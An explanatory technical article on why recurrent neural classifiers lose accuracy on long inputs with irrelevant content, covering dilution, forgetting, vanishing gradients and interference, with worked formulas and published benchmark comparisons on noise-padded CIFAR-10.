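# Why recurrent classifiers lose accuracy on long inputs with irrelevant content, and whether learned attention helps

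## What is a recurrent classifier, and what counts as irrelevant content?

A recurrent classifier is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time, keeps a running summary of what it has read, and gives the whole sequence a single label. The steps may be the words of a text, short slices of a recording, frames of a video or entries in a patient's file. Typical uses are spam detection, sorting documents by topic, speaker recognition and judging the emotion in a voice. Accuracy often falls when the input is long and little of it is relevant to the label. A common response is to add learned attention, which gives some steps more weight than others. The usual argument for attention, that a network without it treats every step alike, is only partly right.

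The general task is sequence classification, in which the input is a sequence and the output is its class (Shen and Lee, 2016, *Neural Attention Models for Sequence Classification*). Recurrent networks are no longer the usual tool for text. The transformer, which relates all positions of an input to one another directly, became more popular after 2017 (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Recurrent networks are still used for time series such as earthquake signals and medical records.

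Suppose a 300-word film review retells the plot, lists the cast and describes the cinema, with two sentences of opinion in the middle: "I enjoyed this film far more than I expected. I would gladly watch it again." The correct label is "positive", and only those fifteen words, the relevant steps, support it. The other 285 words are distractors, which carry no evidence about the label. This length is ordinary for a film review. *Slower is Better* (2021) reports that reviews in the IMDb collection, a standard set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, range from 5 to 2,789 words, with a median of 202.

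### How the network reads

At step $t$ the network combines the current input $x_t$ (for text, a vector that stands for one word) with its previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$. The hidden state is a vector of fixed size and, in a plain recurrent network (RNN), the only record of everything read so far. Leaving out constant bias terms, the plain update is

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

where $g$ is a squashing function such as tanh, and training sets the matrices $U$ and $W$. The same two matrices apply at every step. Whether the review has 5 words or 2,789, the summary has the same number of coordinates, and the plain update recomputes all of them at every word, relevant or not.

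The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and controls access to it with gates. A gate is a vector of learned values between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector coordinate by coordinate. The LSTM computes three of them, along with a candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ for what to write into the cell:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1}), \quad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1}), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1})$$

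$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1})$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which produces values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell is kept; despite the gate's name, a value near 1 means keep. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate is added. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the output gate $o_t$ as determining whether the memory cell should influence the output at the current step.

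Suppose one coordinate of the cell is 0.8 after "I enjoyed this film", and the next words describe the car park. If that coordinate's forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0 during the description, the value stays at 0.8. If the forget gate is 0.5 and the input gate is 0, the value falls to 0.4 after one word and 0.2 after two. An LSTM can therefore keep information through irrelevant words, but training may not find the gate settings that do this.

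A simpler gated design is the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues introduced in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014). It has no separate cell. An update gate $z_t$ mixes the old state with a candidate:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state the GRU uses to compute the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$. Because the two mixing weights sum to 1, a GRU that keeps more of the old state in some coordinate must take less of the candidate there, whereas an LSTM can keep more of its old state and still add more new content.

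Both designs also come in two-way versions. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards over the same input and joins their states, so the vector at each word reflects the words before and after it.

### From many hidden states to one label

Once the network has read all $n$ steps there are $n$ hidden states and only one label to give. The readout is the rule that turns those states into a single vector $s$, from which a final layer computes the class scores. The simplest is the last-state readout:

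$$s = h_n$$

For a BiLSTM it joins the final state of each direction, which means the forward state at the last word and the backward state at the first. Mean pooling averages all the states, and max pooling takes the largest value that each coordinate $j$ reaches anywhere in the sequence:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t \qquad\qquad s^{(j)} = \max_{1 \le t \le n} h_t^{(j)}$$

Suppose a toy input has four steps with two-coordinate states (0.1, 0.0), (0.9, −0.2), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.0, 0.3), and only the second step matters. The last-state readout gives (0.0, 0.3), with no visible trace of the 0.9. Mean pooling gives (0.3, 0.05), and max pooling gives (0.9, 0.3). This example favors max pooling because the useful value happens to be the largest. An irrelevant step with a first coordinate of 0.95 would have displaced it.

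Attention pooling computes a weighted average $s = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. The weights $\alpha_t$ are non-negative, sum to 1 and depend on the input, so the network can learn to give some steps a large weight and others almost none.

All of these methods are still in use. *Machine learning approaches to seismic event classification in the Ostrava region* (2025) compares an LSTM that uses only its final state with one that keeps the full sequence of outputs, applies attention among them and then averages the results. *Learning temporal embeddings from electronic health records of chronic kidney disease patients* (2026) compares a plain LSTM with one that uses attention pooling. For sentiment analysis, lecturers at Stanford (2022) taught that taking the mean or maximum of all the hidden states is usually better than taking the last one.

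### Does a network without attention treat every step equally?

Many papers, including *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025), introduce attention by contrasting it with treating all input elements equally. *ATP* (2022) similarly states that a standard BiLSTM cannot detect which words matter because it performs the same operation on each one.

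The inference in *ATP* does not hold because the gates depend on the word, so the same operation can give different results at different words. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied the hidden states of plain RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs trained to classify reviews. Words such as "amazing" pushed the hidden state one way along a line, words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words barely moved it. These networks kept something close to a running total of sentiment without using attention.

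Of the three readouts without learned weights, only mean pooling weights every timestep equally. In the 300-word review, each hidden state gets a weight of 1/300, so the fifteen states at the opinion words get 5% of the total. Equal weights on states don't give words equal influence, because in a forward network the first word can affect all 300 states and the last word only one. The effect of "enjoyed" can persist in the states that follow it, so the 5% may understate what the opinion contributes. Max pooling takes each coordinate from a single timestep, and the other timesteps contribute nothing to that coordinate.

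A last-state readout assigns no explicit weights to words. A word's contribution depends on how much of its effect remains after the later updates, and the textbook view is that later words contribute more. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Speech and Language Processing* that the final state naturally reflects more about the end of a sentence than about its beginning. The survey *Text Classification Algorithms* (2019) also warns that later words can be more influential than earlier ones.

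The strength of the tilt varies between networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated their trained networks by linear systems, in which the effect of a word $k$ steps before the end is a sum of components, each shrinking in proportion to $|\lambda|^k$ for its own factor $\lambda$. In their LSTM trained on Yelp business reviews, the slowest component had a time constant of about 1,000 steps and the next two about 100. Over the length of an average review, about 175 words, the slowest component keeps roughly 84% of its part of a word's effect, the next two keep about 17%, and the rest keep less.

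Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that a GRU gave extra weight to the last words of a review, because a word's effect on the score starts high and takes about 50 steps to settle. It also gave extra weight to the first words, because training had shaped the network's initial state to act much like the word "extremely". Recurrent classifiers tend to favour the end of the input, but this tendency is a poor predictor of how any particular trained network behaves.

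A BiLSTM's last-state readout draws on both ends of the input, so the classifier is most likely to lose information in the middle, such as two opinion sentences halfway through a long review. Longpre, Pradhan and colleagues (2016), in *A Way out of the Odyssey*, suspected that a one-way network would lose early information and a two-way network would lose the middle. Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, later found this bias towards both ends in BiLSTMs, even for inputs as short as 30 words.

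### Four kinds of added content

"Long inputs with irrelevant content" runs together at least four things, and there is no reason to expect them to do the same damage.

A review can get longer without including irrelevant content, for example if the writer keeps praising the film. The added steps put more distance between early evidence and the final state, but they also bring more evidence. Longer inputs can improve accuracy. Shen and Lee's plain LSTM classified telephone utterances more accurately when they added three earlier utterances to each input. Remedies for forgetting also don't always help most on the longest texts. Longpre and colleagues gave their classifier an average of all the word vectors alongside the LSTM's final state, and expected the largest gain on long IMDb reviews. The gain there was not significantly larger than on single sentences, though they acknowledged that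 their other improvements may already have captured the benefit.

Neutral filler is material with no content of its own, such as silence or background noise in a recording, or the zeros that programmers add to make the texts in a batch the same length. Filler can still affect a classifier, because even a zero input triggers an update. In the plain RNN the update is $h_t = g(U h_{t-1})$, so the state keeps changing. Reddy and Reddy (2019), in *Effects of padding on LSTMs and CNNs*, padded tweets to 93 steps and trained a four-layer LSTM to classify their sentiment. Its test accuracy was 80.3% with the zeros before the text and 50.1%, which is chance, with the zeros after it. Accuracy on the training tweets was also about 50% in the second case, so the network had failed to learn the task at all. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, by contrast, added 50 padding steps to the end of each review at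 test time, and their trained GRU lost 0.05 percentage points of accuracy.

Filler can harm transformers in a different way. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) changed only the padded length of the input, and about 10% of predicted labels changed across their classifiers. All of these changes came from models built on GPT-2 rather than BERT. The models blocked attention to the padding, but in the GPT-2 classifiers, padding on the left still shifted the position number of every real word.

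Most of the example review is fluent but unrelated text about the plot, the cast and the cinema. It consists of meaningful words, which the network has learned to respond to. Maini and colleagues built a controlled version by attaching random Wikipedia sentences to film reviews, reasoning that statements of fact should not influence the sentiment. Unlike a run of zeros, this text has no uniform signal that a gate could learn to shut out, so the network has to distinguish it from the opinion by its subject matter.

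Misleading text resembles evidence for the wrong label. Our reviewer might add that the previous film in the series was dreadful, or quote a critic who hated this one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from grammar, where the task is to predict each next word in "The flights the airline was canceling were full." The plural "were" depends on "flights", but the singular "airline" is closer and suggests "was". Better memory doesn't solve this problem. If a network keeps a running total of sentiment, it will add "dreadful" to the total, and retaining the word more reliably will make the wrong label more likely. The network needs to represent the fact that "dreadful" describes another film.

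Filler, unrelated text and misleading text can overlap. For example, the plot summary of a horror film is unrelated to the reviewer's opinion but full of words that sound like complaints. Inserting text also makes the input longer, so comparing a review with the same review plus 300 words of encyclopaedia text changes both the length and the amount of irrelevant content. A fairer test would insert equal amounts of filler, unrelated text and misleading text at the same place.

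### The claim

Shen and Lee argue in their abstract that attention helps because it can highlight the important parts of a long input. They say that such an input can include many noisy or irrelevant parts, and that if a classifier treats the information in the whole sequence equally, "the noisy or irrelevant part may degrade the classification performance".

The premise about equal treatment fits mean pooling but not the network Shen and Lee used for comparison, an LSTM whose final output serves as the summary of the input. They criticize that summary for a different reason, which is that with a long input it is likely to contain noisy information from many irrelevant steps. Mean pooling gives irrelevant steps a share of the average in proportion to their number, whatever they contain. When the final output is the summary, the harm depends on how later updates change the evidence already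 in the state. The proportion of irrelevant words doesn't determine that harm, since a gate can in principle hold a coordinate of the state steady through all of them.

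## Why does irrelevant content lower accuracy?

Irrelevant steps can lower accuracy in four ways. They can add noise to an average until the few relevant steps no longer stand out (dilution). The network's record of early evidence can fade before the input ends (forgetting). Training can fail to find weights that use distant evidence, even when such weights exist (failure to learn). Irrelevant steps can also alter the part of the state that holds the evidence (interference). Dilution mainly affects mean pooling, while the other three mainly affect a last-state readout.

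### Dilution

Suppose a mean-pooled classifier gets one number from each step. On each of the $k$ relevant steps the number is $+m$ if the input belongs to class A and $-m$ if it belongs to class B. On the other steps it is zero. Every step, relevant or not, also carries independent random noise with standard deviation $s$. In the average, the signal is $km/n$. The noise is $s/\sqrt{n}$, because independent errors partly cancel. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

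$$\frac{km/n}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{km}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

The classifier answers A if the average is positive and B if it is negative. With Gaussian noise its error rate is $\Phi(-\text{ratio})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For $m = s = 1$ the numbers are:

| Steps $n$ | Ratio, 10 relevant steps | Error | Ratio, a tenth of steps relevant | Error |
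|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.1% | 0.32 | 38% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 16% | 1.0 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 38% | 3.2 | 0.1% |

If the input becomes a hundred times longer but still contains only ten relevant steps, the classifier goes from making almost no errors to doing little better than chance. The same increase improves accuracy when the number of relevant steps grows in proportion to the input, so length alone does not cause the loss here.

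The classifier loses accuracy because it adds up the noise from irrelevant steps along with the signal from relevant ones. With ten relevant steps, the signal in the sum stays at 10 while the noise grows from 3.2 at 10 steps to 31.6 at 1,000, where 990 steps are irrelevant. Dividing by $n$ does not cause the loss, as the word "dilution" suggests, because it shrinks the signal and noise equally and leaves the mean with the same signal-to-noise ratio as the sum.

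*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) derives the same ratio for a harder task, in which the classifier must decide whether a signal is present at all. This halves the distance between the two classes, and with equally common classes the error becomes $\Phi(-\text{ratio}/2)$, which is about 6%, 31% and 44% for the three lengths with ten relevant steps. For a fixed number of relevant steps, the signal on each must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ to keep the error low. This is true even if the classifier gives every position its own weight instead of averaging, because the relevant steps are in different places in different examples. Dilution also slows training. The alignment between the classifier's weights and the true signal after one step of gradient descent shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

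These results concern averages of raw inputs. A recurrent classifier averages hidden states, and training shapes those. An LSTM can learn to close its output gate on irrelevant steps, so that they add almost nothing to the average. If the noise on distractor steps is $r$ instead of $s$, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{km}{\sqrt{k s^2 + (n-k) r^2}}$$

For 10 relevant steps among 1,000, with $m = s = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, the ratio is 2.2 and the error is just over 1%, compared with 38% before. With $r = 0$, the ratio is 3.2 however long the input is.

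A running total of sentiment also counters dilution, because the evidence stays in every later state. This persistence can also hurt the classifier, because neighbouring states then share much of their noise, and shared noise cancels more slowly than the formula implies.

Irrelevant content can lower accuracy even if the encoder outputs 0 for it, when test inputs are longer than training inputs. Suppose a spam filter averages the outputs of a recurrent encoder, which are 1 on relevant steps and 0 on all others. In training, every message has 100 steps, and every spam message has 10 relevant ones. The mean is 0.1 for spam and 0 for other mail, so the final layer learns a threshold halfway between, at 0.05. If longer spam messages still have only 10 relevant steps, the filter starts to fail at 200 steps, where the mean falls to 0.05. At 300 steps the mean is 0.033, and the filter lets the message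 through.

This failure depends on the threshold. If the two classes give scores of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ and the threshold is zero, extra steps that contribute zero shrink both scores but change neither label. Training on messages of up to 1,000 steps would also fix the filter, since a threshold of 0.005 separates the classes at every length in that range. Replacing the mean with a sum works only if the distractors contribute zero. If each contributes 0.01, then 990 of them add 9.9 to the sum, about as much as ten relevant steps.

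### Forgetting

A last-state readout takes no average, but it needs the evidence to last until the end. Consider one coordinate of an LSTM's cell that holds the value $c_0$ after the relevant steps. Suppose its input gate is shut from then on and its forget gate stays at a constant value $f$. After $n$ more steps the cell holds

$$c_n = f^n c_0$$

*Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (Salvador-Pomarol, Montanari and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark with a long gap of this kind. The network receives a small photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, one row of pixels per step for 32 steps. It then receives 968 steps of random noise before it must name the class. At $f = 0.99$, the cell retains $0.99^{968}$, or about 0.00006, of its content through the noise. At $f = 0.999$, it retains 0.38, more than 6,000 times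 as much.

*Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) gives a forget gate with value $f$ a timescale of roughly $1/(1-f)$ steps, which is 100 steps for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. Untrained networks start far below these values, with forget gates clustered around 0.5 under the usual starting weights. A common trick is to add 1 to the input of the gate's logistic function, which raises the gate's typical value to 0.73 and its timescale to about 3.7 steps. Even then, only 4% of a memory is left after ten steps. Training has to raise that input to about 6.9 for the gate to reach 0.999.

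Trained networks often have short memories too. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) estimates timescales from the average forget-gate values of an LSTM trained to predict the next word. More than 90% of the timescales were under 10 steps, and none exceeded 150. A unit with a timescale of 10 steps has a gate value of about 0.9 and retains 0.00003 of its content after 100 steps. But training on next-word prediction encourages a network to rely on recent words, and a classifier trained on whole reviews can retain information for longer, as the Yelp LSTM did.

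The same decay appears in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks that update their memory by a linear rule. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that if every retention factor lies strictly between 0 and 1, the influence of an input on a later output shrinks at least exponentially with distance. This holds even for models such as Mamba, which compute their retention factors from the input. However, the theorem allows very different rates of decay. Over a 300-word review, a largest factor of 0.999 retains 74% of a memory, while a largest factor of 0.9 retains practically nothing.

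Decay does most of its harm in combination with interference from other content entering the state. A cell that holds 0.00006 of its original value still has the right sign, and a readout could in principle multiply it by 17,000 to restore it. In practice, this would also amplify any noise that had reached the cell since.

### Failure to learn

A network may have weights available that would solve the task and never find them. Training works by gradient descent: it changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss $C$, a measure of how wrong the output is. For a last-state readout, the loss depends on an early state $h_\tau$ only through all the states that follow it. The chain rule gives, for any recurrent weight $w$,

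$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w} = \sum_{\tau=1}^{n} \frac{\partial C}{\partial h_n}\,\frac{\partial h_n}{\partial h_\tau}\,\frac{\partial h_\tau}{\partial w}, \qquad \frac{\partial h_n}{\partial h_\tau} = \prod_{t=\tau+1}^{n} \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

where the last factor in the sum counts only the direct effect of $w$ at step $\tau$. The product on the right has one factor for every step between the evidence and the end. If each factor has size at most 0.9, a hundred of them multiply to at most 0.00003. This is the vanishing gradient.

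In the plain RNN, each factor is the recurrent matrix $U$ multiplied by the slope of the squashing function. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 0.25, so the error signal along a chain of single connections shrinks whenever the weights are below 4 in absolute value (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997, *Long Short-Term Memory*). *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) states more generally that gradients must vanish if the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix is below $1/\gamma$ in absolute value, where $\gamma$ is the steepest slope of the squashing function. For matrices that are not symmetric, it is safer to apply this condition to the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

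The gradient terms for the last few steps pass through only a few factors, so the gradient doesn't vanish entirely. El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, describe it as a sum dominated by short-term dependencies. Training continues and the loss may fall, but the weight updates mostly reflect the end of the input.

It might seem that a designer could simply keep every factor near 1. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed why noise makes this hard. Their task is close to the subject here: the first few inputs determine the class, the rest are random noise, and the network answers at the end. They studied a single neuron with state

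$$a_t = w \tanh(a_{t-1}) + u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the input. If $w$ is greater than 1, the neuron has two stable resting states, one positive and one negative, and can store one bit as the sign of its state. Small inputs push the state a little way from rest and it returns.

The return to rest protects the bit but also shrinks the gradient. The state returns because the update shrinks small differences, so the update's derivative at rest is below 1. At $w = 1.25$, noise smaller than about 0.08 cannot flip the sign, however long it lasts, and the derivative at rest is 0.62. At $w = 2$, the sign is safe from noise up to about 0.53, but the derivative is 0.17. Over 17 noise steps, the gradient shrinks to about 0.0003 of its size in the first case and to less than $10^{-13}$ in the second. Bengio and colleagues proved more generally that when networks store information robustly near stable states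 of this kind, the gradient with respect to the past goes to zero.

The experiments made the task as easy as possible by letting training set the informative inputs directly, so it didn't have to learn how to recognize a pattern. Even so, with 3 informative steps out of 20, training rarely succeeded when the noise was large or the initial $w$ was small. At a fixed noise level, success became extremely rare as the sequences grew longer.

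The networks in these experiments were capable of the task. El Hihi and Bengio state that, for a similar problem, even their simplest network had some set of weights that classified every training sequence correctly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that for many such problems, drawing random weights until a network worked was faster than the training methods in the 1994 paper. They took this as a sign that the problems were very simple, and warned that guessing is hopeless on realistic tasks. Their result also shows that suitable weights existed and gradient descent was failing to reach them.

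An LSTM gives the gradient a better path. Along the cell, the direct derivative of $c_n$ with respect to $c_\tau$ is the product of the forget gates in between, so gates near 1 preserve both the gradient and the memory. But if the forget gates are at 0.73 at the start of training, their product over 100 steps is about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. The gates must open for the error signal to reach distant steps, but training relies on that signal to open them. Mean pooling avoids this problem because each state also feeds the average directly, with a weight of $1/n$. At 1,000 steps that weight is 0.001, which is small but usable.

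A recurrent classifier can also fit its training data without learning to use the middle of the input. For example, a BiLSTM with a last-state readout trained on only 1,000 reviews can memorize the labels from the first and last few words, because these differ enough between reviews. Once the network assigns 99% probability to the correct label of a training review, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score has a magnitude of only 0.01. The gradient that could train the gates to carry information from the middle therefore starts small, and it shrinks further as it propagates back through the time steps.

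Maini and colleagues found that their BiLSTM reached nearly 100% training accuracy on 1,000 film reviews while the gradient at the middle word was still about a thousandth of the gradient at the end. Further training narrowed this gap somewhat, but validation accuracy didn't improve because the network had almost no training errors left to correct. With a larger training set, the network takes longer to reach this point, since a rule based on the opening and closing words makes more mistakes on 20,000 reviews than on 1,000.

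### Interference

Suppose now that the network has learned to retain evidence perfectly, with a forget gate of exactly 1. The distractors still pass through the update. If the input gate stays at $i$ during $n$ noise steps, each with an independent candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ of standard deviation $s$, then

$$c_n = c_0 + i \sum_{t=1}^{n} \tilde{c}_t$$

and the noise in the cell has standard deviation $i s \sqrt{n}$. Let $c_0$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to the class, and $s = 1$. With an input gate of 0.1 over 968 steps, the noise grows to 3.1, and the sign of the cell is wrong 37% of the time. An input gate of 0.01 limits the noise to 0.31 and the errors to 0.07%. Lowering the forget gate doesn't help. At $f = 0.999$ and $i = 0.1$ some of the noise decays, but the older signal decays more, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 0.32 to 0.18.

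Misleading distractors do more damage than random ones because their effects don't cancel. If every candidate value is $-1$ and the input gate is 0.01, 100 steps are enough to erase a stored value of $+1$. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the cell by only about 0.1 over those steps.

The original LSTM lets us examine interference separately from forgetting, because it had no forget gate. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber fixed the cell's connection to itself at 1, so its content never decayed. They still needed an input gate because of what they called an "input weight conflict". Without the gate, the same weight has to admit relevant input and keep out later irrelevant input, so training pushes the weight in opposite directions. They noted that the conflict gets worse over longer gaps, because the stored content needs protection for longer.

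*Naju* (2026) proposes a state-space model with independent forget and input gates, which control retention and writing, and offers some evidence that the two can be separated. When the forget gate's starting value was fixed, accuracy on a memory test at 2,048 steps stayed between 99% and 100% across four starting values for the input gate. The paper concludes that the forget gate's bias mainly sets how long memories initially last, while the input gate's bias mainly sets how strongly new inputs are initially written.

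Wang and colleagues found that a small amount of noise can greatly lower accuracy when it comes at the end of the input. They gave several models CIFAR-10 images one pixel at a time, 1,024 steps in all, and replaced some of the pixels with random noise. Replacing the first 32 pixels lowered Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 65.8%, while replacing the last 32 lowered it to 12.6%, close to the 10% that guessing would give.

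Those 32 pixels are a single row at the edge of the picture, so they are unlikely to contain most of the information needed to classify it. A transformer lost only 4.5 points from the same change. Mamba's accuracy probably collapsed because the noise overwhelmed evidence from the other 992 pixels, much of which had already faded by comparison. If so, interference and forgetting both contributed. A fixed-size state doesn't make such a collapse inevitable, since H3, another state-space model in the experiment, fell from 65.4% to 56.9%.

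### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can produce a low score on long inputs, and changing one feature of the data at a time can narrow them down. The table gives the result to expect from each cause when it acts alone.

| Cause | Relevant steps move further from the end | More training examples | Distractors in training as well as at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | No change | Some gain, if the encoder learns to quiet distractors | Large gain, as the encoder and threshold adjust |
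| Forgetting | Steady loss in a one-way network; worst in the middle for a BiLSTM | Little gain unless the gates move closer to 1 | Little gain unless the gates move closer to 1 |
| Failure to learn | Same pattern as forgetting | Often a large gain | Possible loss, because the evidence is now harder to find |
| Interference | Loss when more distractors follow the evidence | Some gain, if the input gate learns to shut | Large gain, if the gate can recognize distractors |

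The last column most clearly separates dilution from failure to learn. Maini and colleagues found that mean pooling performed poorly when encyclopaedia text appeared only at test time, and much better after training on reviews that contained it. This is consistent with the encoder and threshold having adjusted to the distractors. A BiLSTM with a last-state readout did no better than guessing, even after training on 10,000 reviews with such text on both sides. With the text on only one side, the same number of examples brought it close to its accuracy on ordinary reviews. One direction then finished reading at the review, so training had a short path to the evidence.

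Forgetting and failure to learn both depend on the number of steps between the evidence and the readout, so the position of the evidence can't show which one lowered accuracy. Training the network on short sequences first can distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues report that on their storage task, this quickly brought the network to the right region of weights. If a network handles long inputs after starting with short ones but fails otherwise, its memory was adequate and the problem was in training.

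An experimenter can separate forgetting from interference by replacing the noise in a trained network's input with an equally long run of a constant that barely changes the network's state. If forgetting causes the loss of accuracy, the loss should stay the same, but if interference causes it, most of the loss should disappear. The experimenter has to choose the constant carefully, because even a run of zeros can change the state.

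Few published scores come with checks that show why accuracy fell. On the benchmark with 968 noise steps, Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues list an LSTM's accuracy as 11.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The LSTM's gates may have let information about the image fade, the noise may have overwritten it, or the LSTM may never have learned to connect the first 32 steps to the label.

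## Can a recurrent network ignore noise without attention?

A recurrent network can ignore much of the noise in its input without attention if it can detect whether each step is relevant as that step arrives. Much of the evidence comes from noise-padded CIFAR-10, where an LSTM scored 11.6% and guessing gives 10%. Other recurrent networks with states of similar size score close to 60%, and an LSTM with better starting weights comes within a few points of them. Recurrent networks are more firmly limited when a later part of the input determines which earlier parts were relevant.

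### A photograph followed by noise

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the benchmark in *AntisymmetricRNN*. The network receives each of the photograph's 32 rows as 96 numbers (32 pixels in three colours), followed by 968 noise steps, each made up of 96 random numbers from a standard normal distribution. It predicts the label from the final hidden state alone, so it must retain what it extracted from the photograph through all the noise. A readout that averaged or weighted all 1,000 states would have direct access to the first 32, making this a much weaker test of memory.

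Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues compare their own network, SpatialRNN, with published results for other single-layer networks, including these:

| Network | Units | Best accuracy | What preserves the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 128 | 11.6% | Gates |
| GRU | 128 | 43.8% | Gates |
| SpatialRNN | 152 | 57.8% | A wave-like medium that the units share |
| coRNN | 128 | 59.0% | Coupled oscillators |
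| LEM | 128 | 60.5% | Step sizes that depend on the input |

Gaps of a point or two in this table mean little. *Coupled Oscillatory Recurrent Neural Network (coRNN)* (Rusch and Mishra, 2020), which introduced the model, reports a mean of 58.56% over ten retrainings, slightly below the best run in the table. It describes its noise as uniform rather than Gaussian.

Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues then increased the total length from 50 steps to 1,000, which raised the number of noise steps from 18 to 968. SpatialRNN's accuracy stayed almost flat. A memory that faded by a constant factor per step would have lost far more over 968 steps than over 18, and noise that simply accumulated in the state would have grown about sevenfold, since $\sqrt{968/18} \approx 7.3$. On this task, then, forgetting explains few of SpatialRNN's errors, and most of the photographs it misclassified after long noise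 would also have been misclassified after only a few steps of it.

The remaining errors come mainly from the difficulty of recognizing the image. A single recurrent layer that reads a photograph row by row is poorly suited to this task, whereas convolutional networks, which are designed for images, classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly. When Chang and colleagues gave an LSTM the same photographs one pixel at a time without noise, it reached 59.7% accuracy, about the same as coRNN after 968 steps of noise.

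Making the network larger or deeper helps. SpatialRNN's accuracy rises from 45.6% with 32 units to 57.2% with 88, but only to 57.8% with 152. *UnICORNN* (2021) stacks three layers of oscillators and reaches 62.4%. A larger state can compute better features of the photograph or hold more of them, and these figures don't show which explains the gain. At least for SpatialRNN, the limit on accuracy hardly depends on how long the noise lasts.

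### Why the LSTM failed

The LSTM's starting weights probably explain most of its low accuracy of 11.6%, so the result is only weak evidence against gates. Chang and colleagues set the forget gate's bias to 1, as is common, so the gates start near 0.73 and shrink the gradient along the cell at every noise step. After about 330 steps, the gradient is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent, and the computer rounds it to zero.

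Chang and colleagues report that the LSTM failed to train at all. They also trained LSTMs on versions of the task with 100 to 800 steps and measured how strongly the final state depended on the initial one. This dependence quickly fell towards zero as the input got longer. Failure to learn is therefore the best-supported explanation for the 11.6%.

An ablation experiment by Chang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. AntisymmetricRNN keeps its old state and adds a small change at each step, and its recurrent matrix is structured so that the state rotates instead of shrinking. With an input gate, it reached 54.7% accuracy. When Chang and colleagues replaced this matrix with an ordinary one but kept the gate and the small additive steps, accuracy was still 46.2%, so most of the improvement over the LSTM did not depend on the matrix's structure.

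An LSTM can also start with a longer memory. Tallec and Ollivier proposed a method for this in 2018, called chrono initialization. For each cell it draws a number $u$ uniformly between 1 and $T-1$, where $T$ is the longest gap the network should bridge, and sets the bias of the forget gate to $\log u$ and that of the input gate to $-\log u$. If the gates' other inputs are near zero, they start at

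$$f = \frac{u}{1+u}, \qquad i = \frac{1}{1+u}$$

and the timescale $1/(1-f)$ is $1+u$ steps. With $T = 1{,}000$, about half of the cells start with timescales above 500 steps, and a cell with a timescale of 500 keeps 14% of its content through 968 steps. Its input gate starts at 0.002, so it admits little noise. It admits equally little of the photograph, and training has to learn to open the gate for the first 32 rows.

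*ParaRNN* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chrono initialization, and its LSTM reached 56.71% and its GRU 52.90%. Other training details may have contributed, but an improvement of 45 points makes it hard to attribute the earlier low accuracy to the LSTM's basic design.

*Long Expressive Memory for Sequence Modeling* (2021), which introduced LEM, reports a similar benefit from chrono initialization on EigenWorms, a set of 259 recordings of worm movement with 17,984 steps each. An LSTM averaged 38.5% accuracy without chrono initialization and significantly more with it. Chrono initialization also helped LEM when the basic step size was fixed at 1, but not when the step size was tuned. Both adjustments control how quickly the state changes at the start of training, which may be why one can replace the other.

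Cai and colleagues propose ParaRNN, which splits the recurrence into many small units of two coordinates each. The units run in parallel and exchange no information until a later layer combines them. The LSTM version scored 57.07% and the GRU version 53.40%, slightly above the ordinary LSTM and GRU, so retaining a photograph through noise evidently needs little communication within the recurrence.

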